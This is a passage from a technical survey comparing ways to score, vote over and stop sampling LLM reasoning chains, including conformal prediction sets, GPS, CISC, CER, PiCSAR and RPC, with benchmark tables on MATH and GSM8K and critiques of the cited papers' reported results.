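One possible explanation is the length of the text. A trivia answer is a few words long, so its likelihood mostly reflects how certain the model is of the answer. A reasoning chain's likelihood also depends on wording, notation and length, and Zhou and colleagues found that such scores barely separated right chains from wrong ones for the same problem. Max and sum may therefore have relied on a much weaker signal of correctness.

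Even with a perfect signal of difficulty, it can take a lot of computation to cover a given share of all problems. Suppose the model solves 60% of problems with probability 0.7 per chain, another 20% with probability 0.2, and the remaining 20% never, and the target is 75% coverage.

- Drawing 7 chains for every problem gives 75.8% coverage.
- A rule that recognises the easy problems perfectly, stops after 3 chains on those and runs to 25 on all others gives 78.3% coverage, at an average of 11.8 chains. Stopping after 2 chains on the easy problems would give 74.5%, just below the target.

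The adaptive rule samples 25 chains for each problem it can never solve. Max may sample similarly many on MATH, since chains for unsolvable problems probably score low, so sampling continues. Only results for individual problems could confirm this, and the published tables contain averages.

The algorithm's criterion for choosing among valid settings may increase the number of chains drawn. For a set of ten chains, its set-size term is 5, while its term for wasted draws is at most 0.5. Set size therefore determines the choice almost entirely, and a setting that draws 25 chains and keeps 10 can be chosen over one that draws 11 and keeps them all. A user who pays for every chain would want a different criterion, which might narrow the gap between max and first-k.

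These experiments used models released in 2023 and 2024, which write fairly short solutions. Current reasoning models can write thousands of tokens per chain, and their likelihoods and failure rates may behave differently. The ranking of the rules on MATH may not hold for such a model, so the rules would need to be compared again.

### Generative Prediction Sets

Shahrokhi and colleagues ran the comparison mainly to test their own method, Generative Prediction Sets (GPS), which decides how many chains to draw before seeing any of them. It works as follows:

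1. For a separate set of training problems, draw several chains each and estimate the success rate as (right chains + 1) / (chains + 2).
2. Train a predictor that estimates this rate, f, from the text of the problem alone.
3. For each calibration problem, put f into the coin-toss formula to predict the number of chains needed, q.
4. Record how far the position of the first right chain exceeds q, or zero if it does not. If none of the 25 chains is right, treat the position as 26.
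5. Take a high quantile of these shortfalls, as in ordinary conformal prediction, and add it to q for every new problem.

If the total is above 25 chains, GPS abstains on that problem. Otherwise, it draws all the chains at once. Suppose the error limit is 0.10 and the correction from step 5 is 3 chains. A problem with a predicted success rate of 0.4 gets 5 + 3 = 8 chains. At a rate of 0.1 it gets 22 + 3 = 25, and at 0.08 the total is 31, so GPS abstains.

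Unlike the older algorithm, GPS can therefore abstain on individual problems. It can also run all the chains for a problem in parallel, as plain first-k can.

The paper tested two predictors. GPS-L uses linear regression on the log-probability of the prompt. GPS-HS uses a small neural network that takes as input a model's internal state after processing the prompt. OpenAI doesn't expose GPT-4o-mini's internal states, so the network used those of Phi-2.

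The next table compares GPS-HS with plain first-k for GPT-4o-mini on MATH. "Solved" is the share of all test problems for which the method returned a set containing a right answer. GPS has an ordinary conformal guarantee, so Shahrokhi and colleagues gave it tighter error limits to match the two-part guarantee of the other methods. On MATH, a nominal limit of 0.30 became 0.2715 for GPS.

| Error limit | First-k: abstention | First-k: solved | First-k: chains drawn | GPS-HS: abstention | GPS-HS: solved | GPS-HS: chains drawn |
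|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 0% | – | 29% | 64% | 21.3 |
| 0.15 | 100% | 0% | – | 16% | 72% | 18.6 |
| 0.20 | 90% | 8% | 23.7 | 7% | 76% | 15.0 |
| 0.25 | 1% | 77% | 14.8 | 3% | 75% | 10.9 |
| 0.30 | 0% | 73% | 8.5 | 1% | 73% | 8.1 |
| 0.40 | 0% | 65% | 3.9 | 0% | 65% | 4.4 |
| 0.50 | 0% | 55% | 2.0 | 0% | 56% | 2.9 |

The "solved" figures for GPS-HS are the paper's total coverage minus the abstention rate, because total coverage counts abstentions as successes. The paper's own column for this quantity sometimes gives a higher figure. For GPS-L on MATH at a limit of 0.10, it gives 27% even though the method abstained on every problem.

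GPS-HS helps most at strict limits. At a limit of 0.15, it solved 72% of MATH problems, while first-k, max and sum returned nothing. At 0.25, it drew about a quarter fewer chains than plain first-k and less than half as many as max. At looser limits, it had no clear advantage over counting, and at 0.50 it drew more chains. The averages for GPS-HS also appear to leave out the problems it left unanswered, which are usually the hardest.

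Results on GSM8K were similar. With GPT-4o-mini at 0.20, GPS-HS abstained on 4% of problems and solved 81%, while max, sum and both versions of first-k failed in at least 82% of trials. With Llama 3 8B at 0.35, GPS-HS drew 7.9 chains and plain first-k drew 8.1, and both reached 72% coverage.

The quality of the predictor matters a great deal. GPS-L abstained on 97% of MATH problems at a limit of 0.20. Where it did work, it needed about as many chains as plain first-k (for example, 8.8 chains against 8.5 at a limit of 0.30), presumably because the prompt's log-probability is a poor predictor of difficulty.

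GPS also used more labelled data. Its predictor was trained on 2,500 additional problems for MATH, twice the number used for calibration, or 659 for GSM8K. The other methods used none of these. Adding them to the calibration set would have reduced the safety margin in the binomial test and might have allowed first-k to succeed at slightly stricter limits.

### Stopping when new answers become rare

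A different method, from *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025), uses how often each answer appears instead of token probabilities. It starts from the missing mass, the probability that the next sample will give an answer not seen so far. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of answers seen exactly once divided by the number of samples.

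Suppose ten chains for the pens problem give 15 six times, 16 twice, and 1 and 12 once each. Two answers have appeared exactly once, so the estimated missing mass is 2/10, or 20%. The method also estimates how much one more sample would reduce it:

2 × (number of answers seen exactly twice) / (number of samples)²

Here that is 2 × 1 / 100, or 0.02. The method stops sampling when the expected reduction falls below a threshold, which it sets on labelled problems to keep the average number of chains within a chosen limit.

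The final set can contain any of the answers seen so far, along with an "everything else" label that covers all answers the model has not produced. Including this label guarantees coverage but tells the user very little. It works much like abstention, except that the user still sees the other answers in the set.

Noorani and colleagues compared the method with conformal language modeling and with SCOPE-Gen, which samples first and then filters. They used 300 GSM8K problems, answers from Mixtral-8x7B and 50 random splits. Each cell below gives measured coverage, followed by the share of sets containing "everything else".

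| Target coverage | Conformal language modeling | SCOPE-Gen | Missing-mass method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 93% / 74% | 93% / 56% | 96% / 48% |
| 95% | 93% / 70% | 93% / 61% | 95% / 16% |
| 90% | 89% / 54% | 86% / 10% | 89% / 0% |
| 85% | 86% / 48% | 85% / 1% | 84% / 0% |
| 80% | 83% / 48% | 84% / 0% | 79% / 0% |

The missing-mass method had the largest advantage at the 95% target, where it needed the uninformative label in 16% of sets, compared with 61% and 70% for the other two methods. It used no more chains on average than they did. At the 80% and 85% targets, SCOPE-Gen did about as well as the missing-mass method.

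The paper does not identify which set score the conformal language modeling baseline used, so these results can't help rank first-k, max and sum. The baseline also behaved differently from the one in the earlier comparison. At the 80% target, it included "everything else" in 48% of sets, with a standard deviation of 4 points across splits. A method that fails completely in some trials and succeeds in others would vary far more. Noorani and colleagues had to adapt both older methods to produce the special label, which may have affected how well those methods performed.

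A separate test in the paper gives some evidence on adaptive stopping in general. It compared the adaptive stopping rule with a fixed number of samples, much like first-k, and calibrated both the same way. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions designed to be hard for GPT models, adaptive stopping reduced the share of sets with "everything else" from 16% to 11% at a 60% target. At a 70% target, the share barely changed, falling from 23% to 22%.

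Noorani and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are unreliable after only a few samples. If the first two chains agree, the estimated missing mass is 0, yet the formula predicts that one more sample will reduce it by 0.5. The estimate is also 0 if ten chains all make the same mistake, and nothing in the samples indicates that the right answer is absent. Calibration allows for such cases on average but can't identify them individually.

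The method works with closed models that provide no token probabilities. It only needs a way to tell when two answers are the same, which is easy for numerical answers. For other answers, Noorani and colleagues used a Llama model to check whether two answers meant the same thing.

### Spatial reasoning in StepGame

*An Empirical Study of Conformal Prediction in LLM with ASP Scaffolds* (Kaur, McPheat and colleagues, 2025) applied conformal language modeling to StepGame, a collection of spatial puzzles. A simple puzzle might read, "A is to the left of B. C is above B. Where is A relative to C?" The answer is below and to the left. Harder puzzles need more of these steps.

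The language model translates each puzzle into a logic program, and a separate solver works out the answer, so the set contains programs rather than chains of reasoning. The first experiment used max as the set score and ROUGE-L to detect duplicates, on 1,200 puzzles that needed between 1 and 15 steps.

The method produced more accurate results than ordinary sampling, but its guarantee covered only the presence of at least one program in the set that the solver could read. A readable program could still give the wrong answer. For example, a program that wrongly puts A to the right of B is valid code, so it would pass the check.

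Kaur and colleagues also point out that ROUGE-L works poorly for formal languages, because two programs can have almost identical text but produce unrelated answers, like the near-identical maths solutions discussed earlier.

The study offers no evidence on whether max is better than first-k or sum. It does show that a calibrated threshold can fail on harder problems. Calibrating on a more varied mix of puzzles did not improve results on puzzles that needed many more steps.

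## Scoring one answer from the chains that reach it

A set of chains can contain the right answer without identifying it. To choose an answer, a system can group the chains by final answer and score each group. The three rules also apply here. Counting the chains gives a majority vote, adding up their scores gives a weighted vote, and taking the highest score gives best-of-n selection, which returns the answer of the highest-scoring chain.

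### Five chains and two answers

Suppose a model samples five chains for a problem. Their answers, in order, are 36 (chain score 0.95), 42 (0.80), 36 (0.93), 42 (0.78) and 42 (0.81).

| Answer | Votes | Share of votes | Total score | Share of total | Highest score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 3 | 0.60 | 2.39 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 36 | 2 | 0.40 | 1.88 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

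The vote and the weighted vote give 42, while the maximum gives 36. A vote among only the first three chains also gives 36, so the result of the vote depends on when sampling stops. The table doesn't show which answer is right. The two chains for 36 may contain better reasoning, or they may just use more predictable wording.

The weighted vote stays close to the plain one because the scores are similar. The highest is only 1.22 times the lowest, so two chains can never outweigh three. Even with ten chains scored in this range, the weights could only break ties. The closest vote without a tie is five to four, and 5 × 0.78 = 3.90 is still more than 4 × 0.95 = 3.80.

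### Agreement as evidence

A second chain that reaches 42 adds evidence for that answer when we score it, but is redundant when we build a set. If 42 is right, the first chain has already made the set a success, and a rejection rule may drop the second as a duplicate.

Suppose a rejection rule keeps only the first chain for each final answer. Then 36 (likelihood 0.95) and 42 (0.80) have one vote each, and the system picks 36 for its higher likelihood, without taking into account that three of the five chains reached 42.

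Disagreement also affects the two kinds of score differently. A sixth chain that gives 17 with a score of 0.90 raises the total for the whole set from 4.27 to 5.17, which makes sense because the set now covers another possibility. But it lowers 42's share of the votes from 0.60 to 0.50 and its share of the total score from 0.56 to 0.46. A system that needs both kinds of score should count the votes before dropping duplicates.

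Agreement is weaker evidence when chains tend to fail in the same way, because a vote then confirms the shared mistake.

### Weighted votes

In 2022, Wang and colleagues introduced majority voting over sampled chains, which they called self-consistency. They also compared it with weighted sums and weighted averages. An average does not account for how many chains reach an answer, so averaging would select 36 in the example.

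Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, describe the early attempt at weighting by likelihood as a failure and blame chain scores that were too similar to one another. Their own method, confidence-informed self-consistency (CISC), exaggerates the differences before adding the scores up. A chain with score cᵢ gets the weight

exp(cᵢ / T) / (exp(c₁ / T) + … + exp(cₘ / T))

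where m is the number of chains. T is another temperature, separate from the one used in sampling. A very high T makes all the weights equal, which gives a plain vote. As T approaches zero, the chain with the highest score takes all the weight. In the five-chain example, 42's share is 0.57 at T = 1, 0.53 at T = 0.5 and 0.26 at T = 0.1, and the lead passes to 36 at about T = 0.35. Plain voting and best-of-n selection are therefore the two ends of one scale.

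To show what weighting could achieve, Taubenfeld and colleagues imagine a problem with only two possible answers, where 60% of chains are right. Reaching 90% accuracy takes 40 chains with a plain vote, but would take fewer than ten if right chains carried twice the weight of wrong ones. Length-normalised likelihoods rarely separate right chains from wrong ones that clearly.

Taubenfeld and colleagues tested nine open models with between 2 and 123 billion parameters on GSM8K, MATH and two broader tests of knowledge and reasoning, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. The next table gives averages over all models and datasets for weighted votes among ten chains. "Ranking" is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong chain for the same problem in which the right chain scored higher. Calibration errors were measured after temperature scaling.

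| Chain score | Ranking | Calibration error | Chains a plain vote needs to match ten weighted ones | Relative gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 0 or 1 | 52.2% | 0.005 | 11.1 | 0.2% |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 56.1% | 0.046 | 14.4 | 0.4% |
| Length-normalised likelihood | 59.0% | 0.090 | 14.6 | 0.8% |
| Self-verification | 62.3% | 0.030 | 18.6 | 1.1% |

The best-calibrated score helped the vote least, and the gains follow the order in the ranking column. A score that only separates easy problems from hard ones can be perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't affect a vote because it gives all chains for the same problem equal weight.

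The accuracy gain from likelihood is small and relative, so a model that gets 70% right with a plain vote would get about 70.6% right. The saving in chains is more noticeable, but part of it depends on tuning T for each model and type of score, using a tenth of the labelled questions. With raw likelihoods as weights, ten chains matched a plain vote over 13.1 chains, compared with 14.6 after tuning. Some of the remaining advantage may come from breaking ties, which are common in small samples.

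Self-verification did better with little extra computation, since the follow-up question takes only about 20 tokens. It uses different information from the chain's likelihood, so its success doesn't show that max or sum would work better with the likelihoods used earlier.

### Confidence in intermediate answers

Razghandi, Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *CER*, use token probabilities but ignore most of the chain. Their method, Confidence Enhanced Reasoning, prompts the model to state an answer at the end of each step. It multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in each of these answers and then combines the results c₁ … cₙ in a weighted average:

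(1 × c₁ + 2 × c₂ + … + n × cₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

CER gives later steps more weight when it scores a chain. If three intermediate answers have confidences of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.99, their weights are 1, 2 and 3, and the chain score is (0.90 + 1.20 + 2.97) / 6 = 0.845. CER then adds up the scores of the chains that reach the same final answer.

Razghandi and colleagues drew ten chains at temperature 1 for each of 500 problems from GSM8K, MATH and MathQA, another collection of maths problems. From MATH, they kept only problems with numerical answers. Each cell below gives the accuracy of a plain vote, the single chain with the highest length-normalised likelihood, and CER, in that order.

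| Model | GSM8K | MATH | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.6 / 86.2 / 90.0 | 55.4 / 52.8 / 58.2 | 63.2 / 65.2 / 68.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.2 / 59.0 / 65.2 | 20.4 / 20.2 / 24.0 | 20.8 / 20.0 / 22.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 85.0 / 83.8 / 88.8 | 42.5 / 40.0 / 48.0 | 52.0 / 50.0 / 59.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.4 / 77.0 / 82.6 | 51.2 / 42.6 / 56.0 | 59.6 / 54.2 / 62.8 |

Choosing the single most likely chain was less accurate than the plain vote in 11 of 12 cases. CER beat the vote in all 12, by 3.8 points on average. Mistral's gain on MATH is doubtful, because two other tables in the paper give its accuracy with CER as 18.0%, which would be below the vote. A gain of two points is ten problems out of 500, and the tables have no error bars, so the consistent direction of the gains is better evidence than any single figure.

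The paper also tests several alternatives to the weighted average for combining the steps within a chain, including the minimum and the harmonic mean. Every variant still sums the chain scores by answer, so the tests don't compare sum with max across chains. Razghandi and colleagues call the results strikingly similar, but for OLMo on MATH the harmonic mean reached only 40.0%, below the plain vote.

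CER's advantage probably comes from its choice of tokens. If the chains had similar scores, summing them would usually pick the same answer as counting votes, so the scores must have differed enough to change the result. Numbers vary less in wording than whole sentences do. Scoring only the final answer worked less well than scoring all the intermediate answers, which fits the earlier evidence that answer tokens often have probabilities near 1 whether they are right or wrong.

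With a newer reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the gain on GSM8K shrank to 0.4 points (89.8% to 90.2%). The likeliest single chain reached 85.2%.

### Choosing the single best chain

Best-of-n selection returns the answer of one chain, however many others disagree with it. Kang, Zhao and Song proposed a score for this purpose in 2025, called self-certainty. It measures how far the model's probabilities at each position are from an even spread over the vocabulary:

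−(log(V × p₁) + … + log(V × p_V)) / V

Here V is the size of the vocabulary, and p₁ … p_V are the probabilities of all its tokens. The chain score is the average over positions. With a three-token vocabulary, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 1.98, while probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 give 0.02. The formula resembles DeepConf's token confidence, which uses only the most likely tokens.

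PiCSAR, short for Probabilistic Confidence Selection and Ranking, uses the tokens the model actually wrote. Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PiCSAR*, pick the chain with the highest joint likelihood of reasoning and answer:

log P(reasoning | problem) + log P(answer | reasoning, problem)

The first term comes from the original generation. For the second, the method gives the model the reasoning again with an instruction to output the final answer, then records the probability of the model's original answer.

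The reasoning term is a sum of token log-probabilities, so it favours short chains. Suppose one chain has 100 reasoning tokens, each with probability 0.95, and an answer probability of 0.60. Another has 200 tokens, each with probability 0.97, and an answer probability of 0.99. Their scores are −5.64 and −6.10, so the shorter, less certain chain scores higher. A variant, PiCSAR-N, divides the reasoning term by the number of reasoning tokens. The scores become −0.56 and −0.04, and the longer chain scores higher, mainly because of its answer term.

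Leang and colleagues report the following accuracies (%) on MATH-500. Each cell shows the figure for 6 chains, then the figure for a larger sample of 16 or 32. Coverage is for the full set of chains.

| Model | Plain vote | Self-certainty | PiCSAR | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 41.6 / 43.3 | 43.9 / 43.9 | 46.5 / 47.1 | 58.5 / 66.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.3 / 50.1 | 51.0 / 51.1 | 53.3 / 53.9 | 72.8 / 82.2 |
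| Qwen3 8B | 73.0 / 72.3 | 71.9 / 71.8 | 73.7 / 73.4 | 81.1 / 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.6 / 60.8 | 61.8 / 61.7 | 63.7 / 64.1 | 77.1 / 81.7 |

PiCSAR beat the plain vote in all eight comparisons. Its lead was largest for Llama 3.1 8B with six chains, at 7 points, and was under 1 point for Qwen3 with six. On GSM8K with six chains, PiCSAR gained between almost nothing and 2.4 points for these models, while self-certainty gained less than a point. With the larger sample, self-certainty did 2.2 points worse than the vote for Llama 3.1 8B.

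The last column shows how different the two tasks are. For Llama 3.1 8B, drawing more chains raised coverage by 9.4 points but PiCSAR's accuracy by only 0.5. With the larger sample, at least one chain reached the right answer for 82% of problems, and the best selection method selected it for 54%.

The paper's headline gain of 10.18 points on MATH-500, for PiCSAR-N over self-certainty on Llama 3.1 70B, is unreliable. Four of the eight accuracies in that PiCSAR-N row and all eight error bars are identical to those for Qwen3 8B, which suggests a copying mistake. Plain PiCSAR gained 1.9 points over self-certainty in the same comparison. On AIME problems, Leang and colleagues report gains of about 13 points over voting for a distilled DeepSeek model. Each year's contest has 30 problems, so 13 points is about four problems.

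These results conflict with those of Razghandi and colleagues, who also tested choosing the chain with the highest raw likelihood. With Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, this method scored 50.4%, against 55.4% for the vote. PiCSAR adds a separate answer term, but the vote in its comparison is also weaker. A vote over six chains from Llama 3.1 8B scored 46.3%, below the 50.4% for a single chain made by always taking the most likely token. In Razghandi and colleagues' tests, a vote over ten chains did better than a single chain made this way. PiCSAR's vote may be weaker because of how answers were matched. If a program treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different, it splits the votes for a right answer, but best-of-n selection is unaffected. Neither paper tests this explanation.

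Leang and colleagues also divided Llama 3.1 8B's chains by whether each of the two terms was above its median. Accuracy was 71.7% when both terms were high, 62.2% when only the reasoning term was, 39.0% when only the answer term was, and 31.6% when neither was. These groups mix chains from different problems, so part of the difference must come from some problems being easier, and that part doesn't help in choosing between chains for the same problem.

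### Too few samples or wrong probabilities

An answer score can be wrong because the system drew too few chains or because the model favours the wrong answer. Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, separate these two sources of error. Let p be the model's true probability of reaching an answer, p̂ an unbiased estimate of it from the samples, and c equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then the average squared error of the score is

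average of (p̂ − c)² = average of (p̂ − p)² + (p − c)²

They call the first part estimation error and the second model error. For a vote share based on n chains, the estimation error is p(1 − p)/n. Suppose the model reaches the right answer 60% of the time. With five chains, the estimation error is 0.6 × 0.4 / 5 = 0.048, and with fifty it is 0.0048. The model error is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 however many chains the system draws. If the answer it reaches 60% of the time is wrong, the model error is (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36.

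Likelihoods could make the first part shrink faster. Suppose the model can reach an answer through exactly three chains, each with a probability of 0.2. Once each has appeared, the system can add their probabilities and get exactly 0.6, while a vote share would still fluctuate. After 20 draws, the chance of having missed any given chain is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%.

This sum counts each distinct chain once, even if it is sampled several times, because the chain's probability already accounts for how often it should appear. An ordinary vote estimates that frequency from the number of copies.

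The same calculation shows that the advantage can disappear when the probability is spread over many chains. If a million equally likely chains share the 0.6, ten draws find at most ten of them, with a combined probability of at most 0.000006. Zhou, Tan and colleagues acknowledge that convergence slows when probabilities are very low. This case is common, because a reasoning chain of hundreds of tokens usually has a tiny raw probability. If the raw probabilities differ by orders of magnitude, the sum would also be nearly the same as the max.

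Their method, RPC, therefore adds a pruning step. It fits two overlapping distributions to the probabilities of the sampled chains and removes chains that probably belong to the lower one, except those above the overall mean. It then sums the rest by answer. With InternLM2-Math-Plus 7B, the accuracies in per cent, averaged over ten runs, were:

| | MATH | MathOdyssey | OlympiadBench | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
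| Chains per problem | 64 | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| Likeliest single chain | 47.0 | 27.4 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| Plain vote | 50.6 | 28.3 | 11.1 | 9.4 |
| RPC | 52.0 | 31.6 | 11.1 | 9.7 |

Zhou, Tan and colleagues recorded how many chains each method needed to match the vote's best result. RPC needed 32 on MATH instead of 64, and 32 on MathOdyssey instead of 112. Without pruning, the sum halved the number of chains needed on MATH but did not reduce it on MathOdyssey or OlympiadBench. They also report a reduction on AIME, although the sum's listed accuracy there is 9.0%, below the vote's 9.4%. Most of the reliable reduction seems to come from pruning. With another model, DeepSeekMath-RL 7B, RPC's gains over the vote were at most 0.6 points on all four datasets.

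Counting has a much larger advantage in calibration error, which averaged 0.134 for the vote share, 0.124 for RPC and 0.731 for the likeliest chain. If the likeliest chain's score was too high throughout, it averaged between 0.94 and 0.96 on every dataset, while accuracy fell from 47% on MATH to 6% on AIME. Whole chains don't have raw probabilities near 0.95, so scores that high must be length-normalised, and this baseline doesn't directly test the theorem about raw probabilities.

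Under this theory, likelihood therefore has a limited role. It may help when there are few chains and their probabilities are large enough to be informative. With many chains, the vote share already approaches the model's probability for each answer, and the remaining error is model error, which more sampling can't remove.

### When more chains help

A vote with unlimited chains picks the model's most probable answer, so it succeeds only if that answer is right. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, derive conditions of this kind for all three rules. Call the right answer 1 and each wrong answer k. Let p be an answer's probability, and let μ and σ be the mean and the spread (standard deviation) of the scores of the chains that reach it. As the number of chains grows, each rule finds the right answer if the following holds for every k:

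- Majority vote: p₁ > pₖ
- Sum: p₁ × μ₁ > pₖ × μₖ
- Maximum: σ₁ > σₖ

If the inequality points the other way for some wrong answer, the chance of success goes to zero. For a vote among N chains, they prove that the chance of picking the right answer is at least

1 − sum over k of exp(−N(√p₁ − √pₖ)²)

If each chain has a probability of 0.5 of reaching the right answer and 0.3 and 0.2 of reaching two wrong ones, the formula gives the vote at least a 92% chance of picking the right answer with 100 chains. With ten chains, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing, although the vote may still do well.

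Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.40 and one wrong answer has 0.45. Ten chains will include the right answer 99.4% of the time, but a vote among a very large number of chains will almost always pick the wrong one. The sum can correct this only if chains that reach the right answer score at least 1.125 times as high on average as chains that reach the wrong one. Mean scores of 0.90 and 0.88, for example, would not be enough, because their ratio is only 1.02.

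Leang and colleagues' results show the same pattern on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For Qwen3 8B, the larger sample raised coverage from 76% to 86% but lowered the vote's accuracy from 47% to 41%.

The condition for the maximum leaves out an answer's probability and average score because it assumes that scores have a normal distribution, which has no upper limit. With enough draws, the answer with the widest spread of scores produces the highest one. Nguyen and colleagues were considering scores from a reward model, a separate model trained to rate solutions. Length-normalised likelihoods can't exceed 1, so the exact condition doesn't apply to them. But max still has the same weakness when there are many chains, because it depends on the extreme scores for each answer and not on how common the answer is.

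### Does likelihood measure reasoning?

These methods assume that more likely chains tend to be better. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tested this by disrupting the connections between steps before computing the scores. If a score depends on whether each step follows from the last, selecting chains by that score should yield worse chains after the disruption.

They sampled ten chains per problem at temperature 0.8 and left the final answers unchanged. In one test, the model scored each step with the earlier steps removed from its input. In a stricter version, they removed the problem too. They also shuffled the steps and had a model with only 0.5 billion parameters compute the scores. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 in per cent, averaged over selection by length-normalised likelihood, entropy (how spread out the token probabilities are) and self-certainty.

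| Text or model used for scoring | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chain, same model | 94.1 | 36.0 | 44.7 |
| Earlier steps hidden | 95.3 | 35.1 | 44.1 |
| Earlier steps and problem hidden | 95.1 | 33.5 | 43.9 |
| Steps shuffled | 94.3 | 37.3 | 45.5 |
| Original chain, 0.5B model | 94.2 | 36.0 | 43.5 |

Hiding or shuffling the steps barely changed the results. Paraphrasing Qwen's chains lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points, and a short opening section of each chain was enough for competitive selection. Kim and Kim conclude that the scores mainly reflect local fluency and familiar text patterns.

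The paper's GSM8K results are too unreliable to use. Kim and Kim report a score of only 36% for Qwen3 8B, while Leang and colleagues report over 92%. The gap suggests a problem with how Kim and Kim generated or checked the answers.

Kim and Kim also report that Phi's average over five benchmarks falls by 6.9 points when the earlier steps are hidden. But four of the five starting figures are copies of Qwen's. With Phi's own figures from the other tables, the average is 31.9% with or without the earlier steps.

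Accuracy can also stay stable because the scores were of little use to begin with. On GPQA-Diamond, random selection among Phi's chains would get 23.9% right, and selection by confidence got 24.9%. Even if disrupting the reasoning removed that one-point advantage, accuracy would barely change. On MATH-500, Qwen's chains were right so often that any selection rule would do well. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that likelihood is a weak guide for choosing a chain than that it contains no information about reasoning.

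Taubenfeld and colleagues found some contrary evidence. Two human readers looked for signs of poor reasoning in 90 responses to MMLU-Pro questions without seeing the confidence scores. They found such signs in 67% of the responses with low relative confidence and in 33% of those with high relative confidence. The most useful score in that study was self-verification, so the result may not extend to plain likelihood.

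Kim and Kim also tried to isolate the part of the signal that comes from the connections between steps. They computed self-certainty normally, then subtracted half the value computed with the problem and earlier steps hidden. Average accuracy rose from 38.7% to 39.1% over all benchmarks, but only from 63.80% to 63.87% on MATH-500.

### Learning the chain score

A learned score can use patterns that a fixed average misses. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* describes NeuralConf, a small neural network that takes a chain's last 2,048 token-confidence values as input, calculated as in DeepConf. It is not given the problem or the chain's text. It is trained on labelled chains to output a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for chains likely to be right. The system then sums these numbers for each final answer.

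The researchers sampled 128 chains from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for each of 1,200 questions from each dataset. They trained the network on half the questions and kept 300 for the final test. The science and mathematics questions in the last row come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

| Dataset | Plain vote | NeuralConf sum |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.3% | 94.1% |
| MATH | 94.7% | 94.9% |
| MMLU | 81.7% | 82.4% |

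The gains amount to about two questions out of 300 on GSM8K and MMLU, and less than one on MATH. The paper's error bars cover repeated training of the network but not the choice of test questions, so the improvement over voting could be due to chance. NeuralConf ranked individual chains better than DeepConf's fixed scores did, but with 128 votes per problem, a better ranking seldom changes which answer leads.

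It is also unclear what the network learned. It may partly be measuring chain length, as Mallappa found for a DeepConf score on this model, but the NeuralConf experiments did not test for this. Training the network also takes far more labels than fitting CISC's single temperature. It uses 76,800 labelled chains per dataset, from 600 training questions with 128 chains each.

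## Deciding whether to return the leading answer

Once a system has grouped its chains by final answer, it has a leading answer and an answer score, such as that answer's share of the votes. It can return the answer, draw more chains or abstain. Abstaining makes sense if a wrong answer is worse than no answer, for example when a person can take over the unanswered problems.

### Setting the threshold

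Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *Pause and Reflect*, choose the threshold with conformal risk control, a relative of the methods used earlier for sets. The procedure is as follows:

1. Fix the number of chains per problem.
2. For each labelled problem, draw that many chains, group them by answer and compute the leading answer's score.
3. Take the lowest threshold at which the number of wrong answers returned is at most (n + 1) × α − 1, where n is the number of labelled problems and α is the error limit.
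4. On other labelled problems, measure both the accuracy of the returned answers and the share of problems left unanswered.

On a new problem, the system returns the leading answer only if its score is above the threshold. With 200 labelled problems and a 10% limit, step 3 allows at most 19 wrong answers. If the limit is α and there are fewer than 1/α − 1 labelled problems, the system must abstain on every problem, so a 5% limit needs at least 19 labelled problems and a 2% limit needs at least 49.

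The limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all problems, including the unanswered ones. It doesn't guarantee how accurate the returned answers are, so step 4 needs both figures. With Gemma-4-E4B on MATH and a 10% limit, the system gave wrong answers to 9.8% of all problems. But it answered only 31.5% of the problems, and 69.1% of those answers were right.

A fixed threshold does not control errors. Gu and colleagues tried a rule that returned the leading answer whenever it had more than half of the weighted vote. In six of seven tests, the rule exceeded a 5% error limit on every random split of the data.

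A system can also draw more chains when the first few disagree, but it must then follow the same procedure on the labelled problems used for calibration. Mouzouni (2026) proves in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* that a conformal guarantee still holds when the number of samples varies, if the same stopping rule is used in calibration and on new problems and the rule does not depend on the right answer. Calibrating with ten chains per problem and then stopping early on new problems would break the guarantee.

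### What extra chains add

Deciding whether to answer or abstain requires comparing problems with each other, so the useful AUROC is measured across problems. Del and colleagues measured it for three reasoning models on GSM8K, AIME problems and the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro. They drew ten chains per problem and repeatedly took random subsets of two, five or eight. Agreement is the leading answer's share of the votes, and stated confidence is averaged over the chains that reach that answer. Each cell below gives the AUROC averaged over the three datasets, then the figure for GSM8K.

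| Chains | Agreement | Stated confidence | Average of the two signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.713 / 0.687 | – |
| 2 | 0.706 / 0.633 | 0.734 / 0.719 | 0.842 / 0.777 |
| 5 | 0.761 / 0.682 | 0.797 / 0.759 | 0.868 / 0.808 |
| 8 | 0.794 / 0.707 | 0.814 / 0.775 | 0.884 / 0.824 |

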